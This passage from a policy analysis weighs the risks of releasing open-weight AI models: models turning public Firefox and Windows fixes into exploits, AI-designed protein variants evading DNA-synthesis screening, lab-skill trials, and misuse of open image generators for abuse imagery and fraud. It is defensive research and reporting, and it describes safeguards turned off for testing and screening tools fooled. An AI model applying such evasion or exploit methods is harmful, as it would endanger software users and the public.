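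### Why a fix can briefly raise the danger

A fix shows attackers roughly where a flaw is, even if they didn't know it existed. Firefox fixes appear in the public source code before Mozilla ships the version that contains them, so the patch gap begins before anyone can update. Until people install that version, they are in more danger than they were before the fix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 0.1% chance each week of finding a certain flaw unaided, or about 0.4% over four weeks. If a public fix raises the weekly chance to 10% and users take four weeks to install it, the chance that someone builds an attack before then is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), or 86 times as high. But if Mozilla had left the flaw alone for ten years, attackers would have had about a 41% chance of finding it, and users would have remained exposed afterwards. Fixing the flaw is still the better choice,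 and most of the remaining danger comes from the delay in installing the fix. If users installed it within one week, the chance would fall to 10%.

This matters particularly for released models, which are usually weaker than the closed ones that defenders can use. A weak model may be unable to find a well-hidden flaw but able to exploit it once someone has pointed it out. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs of this. GLM-5.3 could apparently use some of the fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. Programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which give defenders early access to strong models, may therefore also help people with weaker models to attack users who have not yet updated.

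### Anthropic's experiment with Firefox and Windows fixes

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* how well Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into exploits. They took 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine from versions released in February and March. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. They counted an exploit as successful if it read a secret file that should have been out of reach, and did so only on the unrepaired copy.

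Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of the 18 fixes in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Half of the fixes in this group appeared at least 19 days before the release that contained them. Mythos Preview needed just under an hour for its first exploit, so an attacker who had started when that fix appeared would have finished 18 days before users could install it.

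The researchers then tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model built any.

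Microsoft had rated 14 of these 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated unlikely. Microsoft bases these ratings on what human experts can do, so an organisation that postpones fixing low-rated flaws may be taking a bigger risk than it thinks.

Both tests were easier for the attacker than a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the sandbox that surrounds it in the browser, and the Windows test assumed that the attacker already had an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also turned off their models' safeguards, and they note that an attacker still has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The results show that one step that used to be slow and require great skill now takes hours. Since the tests used only closed models, they don't show what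 people can do with a released one.

### Epoch's experiment with GLM-5.3

Four months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) supplied that evidence in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the more realistic task of attacking the complete Firefox browser. The model had to write a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

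KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and the public information available on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. From then on it worked alone. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes were security fixes, then choose which flaws to exploit and build the attack.

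GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0 to 158.0.1). Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. They met no refusals from any company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, although they described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 covers an attack made after the preparation was done. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. A criminal could skip some of that work but would probably fail several times before the method became reliable, so the first successful attack would cost more than $1,000. Later ones might cost about that much.

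The attacks on the latest versions also required GLM-5.3 to combine the flaw revealed by the public fix with the separate, unpublished one. Epoch reported this second flaw to Mozilla, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October. To repeat the experiment, an attacker now needs another flaw of the same kind. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

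A smaller test gave a different result for Chrome users who are behind on updates. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model than GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. According to Kumari, the model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took twenty minutes of a person's attention. Known flaws are much easier to exploit than a current version of the browser. Chrome users who updated promptly were probably safe from this attack, but almost anybody could afford to use it against those who hadn't.

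### Closing the gap before release

Mozilla has responded by giving attackers less time. It halved the interval between major versions of Firefox and moved to weekly updates. It has also gone back to keeping some tests secret until users have the fix, because a test for a flaw also shows how to trigger it. Google now updates Chrome every week too.

Weekly updates may still be too slow. Suppose a fix becomes visible seven days before its release, users install it two days after release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. The attacker can then use the exploit for seven days (7 + 2 − 2). If every weekly release contains one fix that the attacker can use, users are always exposed, because a new exploit is ready just as the last one stops working. Exposure would fall to three days in every seven if fixes became visible only three days before release, and to zero if they stayed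 private until release day.

Here the danger to people who update promptly stays the same for as long as the maker keeps revealing fixes early, whereas in the worked estimate the danger shrinks as defenders repair more targets. GLM-5.3's success against six versions in a row fits this pattern. Mozilla can end this danger by changing how it releases fixes, even if Firefox still has undiscovered flaws.

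There are limits to this. Antipov notes that a browser needs several days of testing before release, and a public project does much of its testing in the open. With its newest idea, Mozilla accepts that some fixes will be visible early. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to avoid revealing fixes for the sandbox at the same time as fixes for the code that runs inside it. An attacker could then learn half of what an attack requires from the public code but would have to find the other half alone. GLM-5.3 found the other half alone in October, so staggering the fixes would make attacks harder without preventing them. Mozilla has not announced when it will start.

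Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed does not always stop others from finding it. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, well before a public fix existed. Even a message asking a few trusted people to prepare for an update could give enough of a clue. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Himanshu Anand argues that it is no longer safe to allow the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw privately. Software makers therefore have less time both before and after a fix becomes visible.

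### Installation

A fix's effect depends on how soon people install it. Firefox users only have to restart the browser. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers automatically. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the computers and forces them to restart on day 11, which Xiao and colleagues regard as fast. In their test, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first of these computers received the update.

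Companies usually take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their other software. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that their technical staff often have to check that an update won't crash systems before installing it, and may have to switch a system off to install it. These are good reasons for delay, and when fixes arrive faster, the problem gets worse because each one needs testing.

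The delays used to matter less because attackers were slow as well. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws that were exploited after a fix was available, and attackers had taken a month or longer to exploit 16 of them. In 2026, Digital Today reports, attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. Attackers exploited a flaw in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours. Neither case shows that the attackers used AI, but an organisation that installs updates after 11 days would have been too late in both.

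EternalBlue is an older example of what happens when a fix exists but people don't install it. The US National Security Agency built it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft published a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit on the internet. In May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Another destructive program, NotPetya, used it in June.

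Like the weights of a published model, EternalBlue was a file that nobody could withdraw. It did great damage even though the fix had been released first, and it can still do damage on any computer that never received the update. That single update is enough to protect a computer from EternalBlue, but a model can look for other flaws, so a computer has to keep receiving updates to stay safe from it.

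### Equipment that stays exposed

Some software stops receiving fixes. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or on versions of macOS up to 10.14. Tamindir reports that Mozilla still updates an older version for these systems, but only until March 2027. After that, any flaw that models find in the old version will remain for as long as people use it.

Fixes made for newer versions can also reveal flaws in old ones, because the two usually share a lot of code. An attacker can study each new fix to Firefox and check whether the abandoned version has the same flaw. Each fix could therefore put users of the abandoned version at greater risk, since they never receive it.

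Updating is harder for equipment that people don't think of as computers. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected everyday objects. Owners may be able to update these only during fixed maintenance periods, and some may have promised to keep them running without interruption. Often only the manufacturer can change the software, so a hospital with a flawed scanner may have to wait for a fix from a company that has lost interest in the product.

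Attackers have had less reason to study such equipment, since doing so takes skill and each device has relatively few users. Cheap models reduce the skill required. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, researchers also found exploitable flaws in drivers for wireless and graphics hardware and in the software of network-connected devices. A browser's maker can repair a flaw like this within days, but if a router's manufacturer no longer exists, the owner can only disconnect the router, put some protection in front of it or replace it.

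Old flaws remain useful to attackers even after fixes exist. According to Axios, most attacks exploit publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. The blog Hive Security, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says exploiting flaws was the most common way into systems, used in 31% of breaches. That figure doesn't separate old flaws from new ones or show what share of computers are vulnerable.

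### Which software behaves as patchable

Software falls into several groups that differ a great deal in how quickly a fix protects people.

| Software | What slows the update | From a visible fix to most users | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves | Testing before release, then a restart | One to four weeks | Users of systems the browser no longer supports |
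| Office computers with managed updates | Staged distribution and restarts | About 11 days | Computers outside the service |
| Other business software and servers | Testing and downtime | Many weeks or months | Flaws that nobody gets round to repairing |
| Industrial, medical and embedded equipment | Maintenance periods and dependence on the manufacturer | Months, or never | Possibly most of the equipment |

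Browsers and managed office computers are clearly patchable targets. When the maker knows about a flaw, the danger to most users passes within about a month, and it could pass sooner as release schedules shorten. Business software is patchable in principle, but updates are so slow that an attacker with a capable open model has time to exploit the flaw behind nearly every important fix. Equipment that nobody updates remains unpatchable.

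These times start when a fix becomes visible, so they leave out the search for the flaw, which is likely to take longest. Mozilla has more money and skill than most software makers and early access to the strongest models, yet it was still finding many flaws after eight months. The worked estimate assumed that the share of repairable targets still exposed halves every three months. That rate is too slow for a known browser flaw, but it may be too fast for all the flaws a model could find.

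The result depends moderately on this assumption. If a substitute appears after six months and defenders never repair 10% of targets, the release adds about 3.5 months of full-exposure harm at the original repair speed. It adds 1.9 months if the exposed part halves every month, and 4.5 months if the exposed part halves every six months. A larger remainder has a similar effect to slower repair. If defenders never repair half of the targets but repair the others at the original speed, the release adds 4.6 months.

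There is no reliable count of how much software falls into the last row of the table. Abbasi's figure of 9% for known flaws that organisations leave unrepaired covers only flaws with a published fix, so it probably omits devices without a supplier. An unrepaired remainder of about a tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary company, but too high for an up-to-date browser and much too low for a factory or hospital full of old equipment.

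The remaining unpatched equipment can also matter more than its share suggests, because people update some of the most critical equipment least often.

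## Biology: dangers that no software update removes

Mozilla can protect most Firefox users from a known flaw within a few weeks by sending out an update, but human bodies can't be updated this way. Vaccination comes closest, but each person has to be vaccinated separately, a vaccine usually works against one disease, and children don't inherit the protection. Most countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox by the early 1980s because the disease had disappeared, so most people alive today have no immunity to it and the world is more vulnerable to it than it was fifty years ago.

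Knowledge about pathogens also stays useful, and because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, one success may be enough.

For these reasons, biology is the standard example of an unpatchable target. The label fits the human body well but the whole route to an attack less well, because besides getting a model's advice, an attacker must obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. The attack will also do less damage if health services notice the outbreak early and can protect people. Defenders can make progress on all of these, though at very different speeds.

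### How long each defence takes

Covid-19 provides the best evidence on how quickly most biological defences can be put in place. The times in the table, except those for DNA screening, come from that pandemic and are measured from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome.

| Defence | Time to deploy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Ten months for one major software update | Suppliers that don't screen |
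| Detection | Days to design a laboratory test, then weeks or months to supply enough of them | Somebody first has to notice a new disease |
| Protective equipment | Days from a stockpile, months if factories have to expand | Someone has to pay for the stockpile in advance |
| Existing drugs | Five months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives | Few old drugs work against a new disease |
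| New treatments | Ten months for the first antibody drug, almost two years for the antiviral Paxlovid | Trials and manufacturing |
| Vaccines | Eleven months to the first authorisation, then nearly another year to give half the world a first dose | Trials, manufacturing and delivery |

In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening helps society avoid an attack, protective equipment defends people during one, and treatments remedy some of the harm. Vaccines can be a defence or a remedy, depending on whether people get them in time.

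These times may be close to the best governments can manage, because scientists already knew a similar virus and rich countries spent enormous sums. Even so, an epidemic that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so a vaccine that takes eleven months can't prevent the early deaths. Preparation helps most with defences that can be stored in advance, which is why Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment.

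### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can refuse to make dangerous sequences. IFP's think-tank report *How to secure the DNA supply chain* considers this currently the best place to stop an attack, partly because only a few companies make complex genes. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

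According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, suppliers use software to compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches for review. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled threats, traces the practice to voluntary industry standards in 2009 and US government guidance in 2010. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, New Zealand and the EU have also put forward guidance or laws. Screening software can therefore change within months, but getting suppliers in many countries to use it takes much longer.

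Screening works only if a dangerous sequence resembles something in the database. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether freely available AI design tools could exploit this.

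According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, researchers started with 72 legally controlled proteins and generated more than 70,000 altered sequences. They ran the sequences through screening software from four providers but never made any of them in a laboratory. The software often recognised the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones, and one tool flagged only about 23% of them.

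The researchers then worked with the software's developers on updates, which took ten months according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. eWeek reports that average detection rose to 72%. An earlier report by the same team, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average of 97%, but only for the variants that computer measures suggested were most likely to work. The 72% probably covers a wider set, including many that would be useless to an attacker.

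The updated software still missed about 3% of the most worrying group. Nobody knows whether any of those would work, because the predictions came from computers. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for the updated software to miss it while keeping the protein working.

The design tools are open source and still available, but they became less dangerous because the screening software improved. This is the best example in biology of an irreversible release that turned out to be less harmful than it first appeared. One part of the defence against biological attack can therefore be patched, although the patch took ten months, while a browser maker might need a week or two.

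An attacker might also try ordering short pieces instead of a whole gene. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pieces of 5,505 sequences. Without further changes, two of the four updated tools reliably caught pieces as short as those covered by a stricter US recommendation for October 2026. A third tool missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

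The researchers tested only altered sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected when intact. Their results show that cutting up a detectable sequence rarely hides it, but they don't show how well the tools handle sequences the tools had previously missed.

Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Existing software could not detect working proteins that bear almost no resemblance to natural ones. Current design tools mostly cannot produce such proteins, so defenders still have some time, though nobody knows how much. Researchers are trying to build screening that predicts what a sequence does, which *Beyond sequence similarity* also recommends, but no such system is ready for use.

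### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Screening controls one of the materials an attacker needs. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, and language models could reduce that need by advising a beginner at each step. They already look capable of this on written questions. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) cites a result from early 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

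*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

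The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. Their only training was in safety, plus a short general course on using AI. The study mainly measured how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

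Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference less likely to be due to chance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

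The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do the work by hand. People in the AI group became less convinced over time that AI was helping them.

### What the trial can and cannot tell us

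The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

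The models were also much weaker than today's. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 already outscores it, so an attacker can now download a better model than participants had for most of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Other features of the trial make an attack look easier than it would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into distinct tasks and simplified some of them. A participant who succeeded might still have been unable to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. On the other hand, participants couldn't study the tasks at home and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could practise for years.

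Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks, five of them without any AI. Laboratory skill is therefore a serious but not absolute obstacle, and if thousands of people tried for long enough, some would probably acquire it.

Later evidence comes mostly from written work. In one trial, novices with AI scored about four times as high as novices without it on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, although they often did worse than the models alone. Anthropic had people with PhDs in biology write plans for a biological catastrophe. The plans scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but assessors judged none fully workable. Experts are a greater concern than novices in one respect, because they already have the laboratory skills and can recognise bad advice.

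Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, or any large one with trained biologists. *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a smaller experiment in which OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up had GPT-5 improve an ordinary laboratory method over several rounds of physical tests. This suggests that a model can contribute more when experimental results correct its mistakes. The experiment did not test whether the model could help a beginner.

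### Biology tests of open-weight models in 2026

Developers have published more biological assessments of open models in 2026. The most useful, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), uses the same tests to compare the company's own model, Beam, with twelve others, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unlike CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, these tests check whether the answers are correct. The human figures in the table are roughly what a typical specialist scored, sometimes on questions chosen to match their expertise.

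| Subject | Human specialists | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | Beam, 61% |

All thirteen models beat the human figure on the pathogen questions, and the weakest scored 48.3%. By November 2026, therefore, at least thirteen open models that outscored specialists on this test were available. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, was more than a year old.

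This supports the view that one more release of the same kind adds little danger. Reflection AI used that reasoning when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means that the model doesn't materially increase the danger compared with similar open models, though the danger could still be large.

The tests also have the weakness that the laboratory trial exposed, because a model that answers questions better than a virologist may still give a beginner little help with laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that its knowledge tests don't measure whether a user would do better in a laboratory.

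The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes Meta's private tests of an open programming model on tasks that correspond directly to producing harmful biological agents, or safe stand-ins for them. It concludes that publishing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. These tests are closer to the real concern than general biology questions are, but outsiders can't repeat them.

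Developers of closed models now treat their own models as more dangerous than this. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about a test of which biology questions models refuse, reports that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had reached its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and help for experts. OpenAI likewise puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. The developer of an equally capable open model could not rely on such safeguards.

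### Removing knowledge before release

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it an ability it never learned. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and the filtered models didn't lose ability on unrelated tasks. Methods for making a finished model forget something have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

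Filtering the training data makes a model less useful to an attacker for as long as copies of it exist, so it suits a target that defenders can't repair. But an attacker can give the model the missing documents while using it, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which ability.

### How the danger changes with time

Newer models can help defenders in biology, as they help software makers. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have designed proteins that bind to influenza and to the virus that causes Covid-19, which could lead to treatments and better detection. Future screening will also need to predict what unfamiliar DNA sequences do, a task well suited to AI.

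Better models will probably speed up vaccines much less. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but US authorisation took another eleven months. Designing it instantly would have saved only those few days, unless AI had also shortened trials and manufacturing. A better model is therefore more likely to help defenders stop a dangerous order than vaccinate the world before an epidemic spreads.

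The worked estimate, here with invented inputs, shows how much a slow defence can achieve. Suppose that a new closed model makes attacks easier, equivalent open models follow after six and twelve months, and defenders need ten months to introduce a screening update that stops half the attacks. The first open release then adds 5 months of full-exposure harm instead of 6, because the update arrives only two months before the second open model, which could substitute for the first. The two-year total from all open models falls more, from 18 months to 11. If defenders had prepared the update before the closed model appeared, the figures would be 3 and 9 months. Starting early would therefore help considerably, even though it would not make the human body easier to protect.

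The danger from an old biological model could also rise, unlike the danger from a browser exploit. Today, the user must still do the physical work, however much the model knows. If automated laboratories or simpler equipment reduced the skill required, the same advice would become more useful without any change to the weights. Materials could also become easier to obtain. *ADAPT* notes that the screening industry has already revised its rules, partly in response to desktop machines that could let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier.

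Physical skill and access to materials probably remain the main constraints for beginners, but the evidence for this is strongest for models that are now more than a year old. Skill limits people trained in biology much less, so screening and other controls on materials matter more for them. A model's biological danger is therefore likely to last for years, and will fall only if defenders improve those controls faster than technology makes them easier to avoid.

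For a developer, the most important release will be the first open model that clearly helps people succeed at laboratory work. Many models already have similar knowledge and could replace one another on written tests, but their scores are not evidence that another model could provide this more dangerous practical help. Before publishing a model well ahead of other open ones, a developer would need evidence from laboratory work with people of different skill levels, because defenders may need a year or more to respond if the developer misjudges the danger.

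## Images, fraud and persuasion: when the target is a person

Humiliating a classmate with a fake picture or robbing a pensioner with a cloned voice doesn't require a laboratory or a browser flaw. These attacks target people's trust and judgement, which can't be patched like software. But sexual imagery, fraud and persuasion differ in how good a model an attacker needs and in what defenders can do.

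### Abuse imagery and the models behind it

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to search for child sexual abuse material and get it taken down. In 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic abuse. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them on their own machines without anyone moderating the prompts. Some dark-web forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine to make such material, because they fear the activity could be traced.

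People also use open models to make sexual images of adults who haven't consented. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted more than 34,000 models that imitate particular real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. In a closer check of about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people imitated were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of these models are *LoRAs*, small add-on files that adjust a larger model's output, and making one can take as few as 20 photographs. Many have tags or descriptions suggesting that they are meant for sexual images, though not all are.

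*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared how people used three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators from Stability AI and its partners.

| Version | Release | Explicit images removed from training data | Explicit models on Civitai built from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August to October 2022 | No | 37,075 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Yes | 186 |
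| SDXL | July 2023 | Not reported | 19,015 |

Stability AI advertised version 2.0 as a big improvement, but people who wanted explicit images stayed with the older version. Kamachee and colleagues use explicit content in general as a stand-in for images made without consent, which nobody can count directly. They also acknowledge that changes in the models' design may explain part of the difference. Even so, the gap between 186 and 37,075 is very large, and it suggests that filtering the training data worked.

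### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway, with funding from Stability AI, created Stable Diffusion 1.5, which IEEE Spectrum describes as particularly implicated in producing child abuse imagery. The 1.x models were trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that the collection contained child abuse material, and its maintainers published a cleaned version in August 2024. This did not change models already trained on the original, and Thiel called for those "tainted models" to be withdrawn too.

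Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024. It called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 stayed online. In the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone who could no longer reach the original page got a reply pointing to another with the same content. The uploader flishh labels a further copy as a mirror of Runway's in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the uploader ZXC172 offers an archived copy and warns that the model is several major generations behind.

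People kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite its age. Around the start of 2025, several months after the withdrawal, Hawkins and colleagues found that it had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for Flux, a much newer and better open model. Most of those downloads were presumably harmless, but the withdrawal had clearly not made the model hard to get.

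### Why better models do not reduce this harm

Offenders have no reason to switch to a better image generator that blocks their requests. They can keep using old copies, so they will always have at least the ability they had in 2022.

A fake picture can hurt the person in it as soon as they are recognisable and the picture is realistic enough to pass around. When IWF analysts surveyed one dark-web forum in 2024, 90% of the AI-generated images they assessed were already realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs.

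The add-ons also keep old models in use, since a LoRA generally works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some built to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Offenders have made free add-ons from pictures of a woman the IWF calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. The files are small and run offline, so nobody can be sure of removing them.

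In July 2023, Stability AI itself released SDXL, a substitute for Stable Diffusion 1.5 for making explicit images. By the method of the worked estimate, 1.5 added little harm from then on, although the abuse continued.

New open models can still make matters worse if they do something the old ones could not. By 2025 another still-image generator would have added little, but the first good open video models gave offenders a new ability. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that several open video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, which fits its analysts' impression that offenders were moving from stills to video. The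 rise in videos is too large to dismiss, but the counts depend partly on where the analysts look, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate of growth.

The developers of those video models reported few precautions. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families and found no developer that described testing its models after fine-tuning for explicit content. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered the training data for Wan 2.x. But in searches for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of the site, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the results across the families they could count, so developers can't assume that any filter is enough.

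### What defenders can still change

Kamachee and colleagues argue that later precautions still help even though the old models can't be recalled, because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and compare the problem to piracy. Determined people can always find pirated films, but one study they cite concluded that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Like takedowns of language models, such precautions are more likely to stop a schoolboy looking for an app that undresses his classmates than members of a dark-web forum who already have the files.

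Hosting sites can make the tools harder to find, at least for a while. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for almost five months despite requests to remove them.

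Closed models can be misused too. In January 2026 a researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images from xAI's closed Grok model in one hour. Because xAI ran the service itself, it could restrict Grok afterwards, and it partly did so.

Governments can prosecute people who keep the files. The British government has proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse material, and South Korea has made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Such laws may deter casual offenders, but they don't make the tools less capable.

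### Fraud, and changing what counts as proof

Fraudsters don't need the newest model for many scams either. Criminals were imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone before 2020, and a small open model can write a plausible fake message from a bank. Newer systems can also hold live conversations and work in more languages.

A company or bank, unlike the victim of a fake picture, can change its procedures so that a convincing imitation is no longer enough to defraud it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters because he trusted the faked faces and voices of his colleagues on a video call. If the firm had required him to ring a senior colleague back on a number it already held before paying, the quality of the fakes would hardly have mattered.

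Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude imitation of a manager fools 10% of employees and a perfect one fools 50%. If 95% of employees call the manager back before paying, the success rates fall to 0.5% and 2.5%, and the better model's advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to 2. A persuasive caller may talk some employees out of calling back, so the rule protects better if the payment system enforces it, for example by requiring a second person's approval. Families can check callers in a similar way by agreeing on a code word.

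British banks provide some evidence that procedures can limit losses. In 2020 the largest banks began checking whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of scams that trick people into making a transfer, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. Losses to these scams fell from about £583 million in 2021 to about £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the industry's trade body, but rose again in the first half of 2025.

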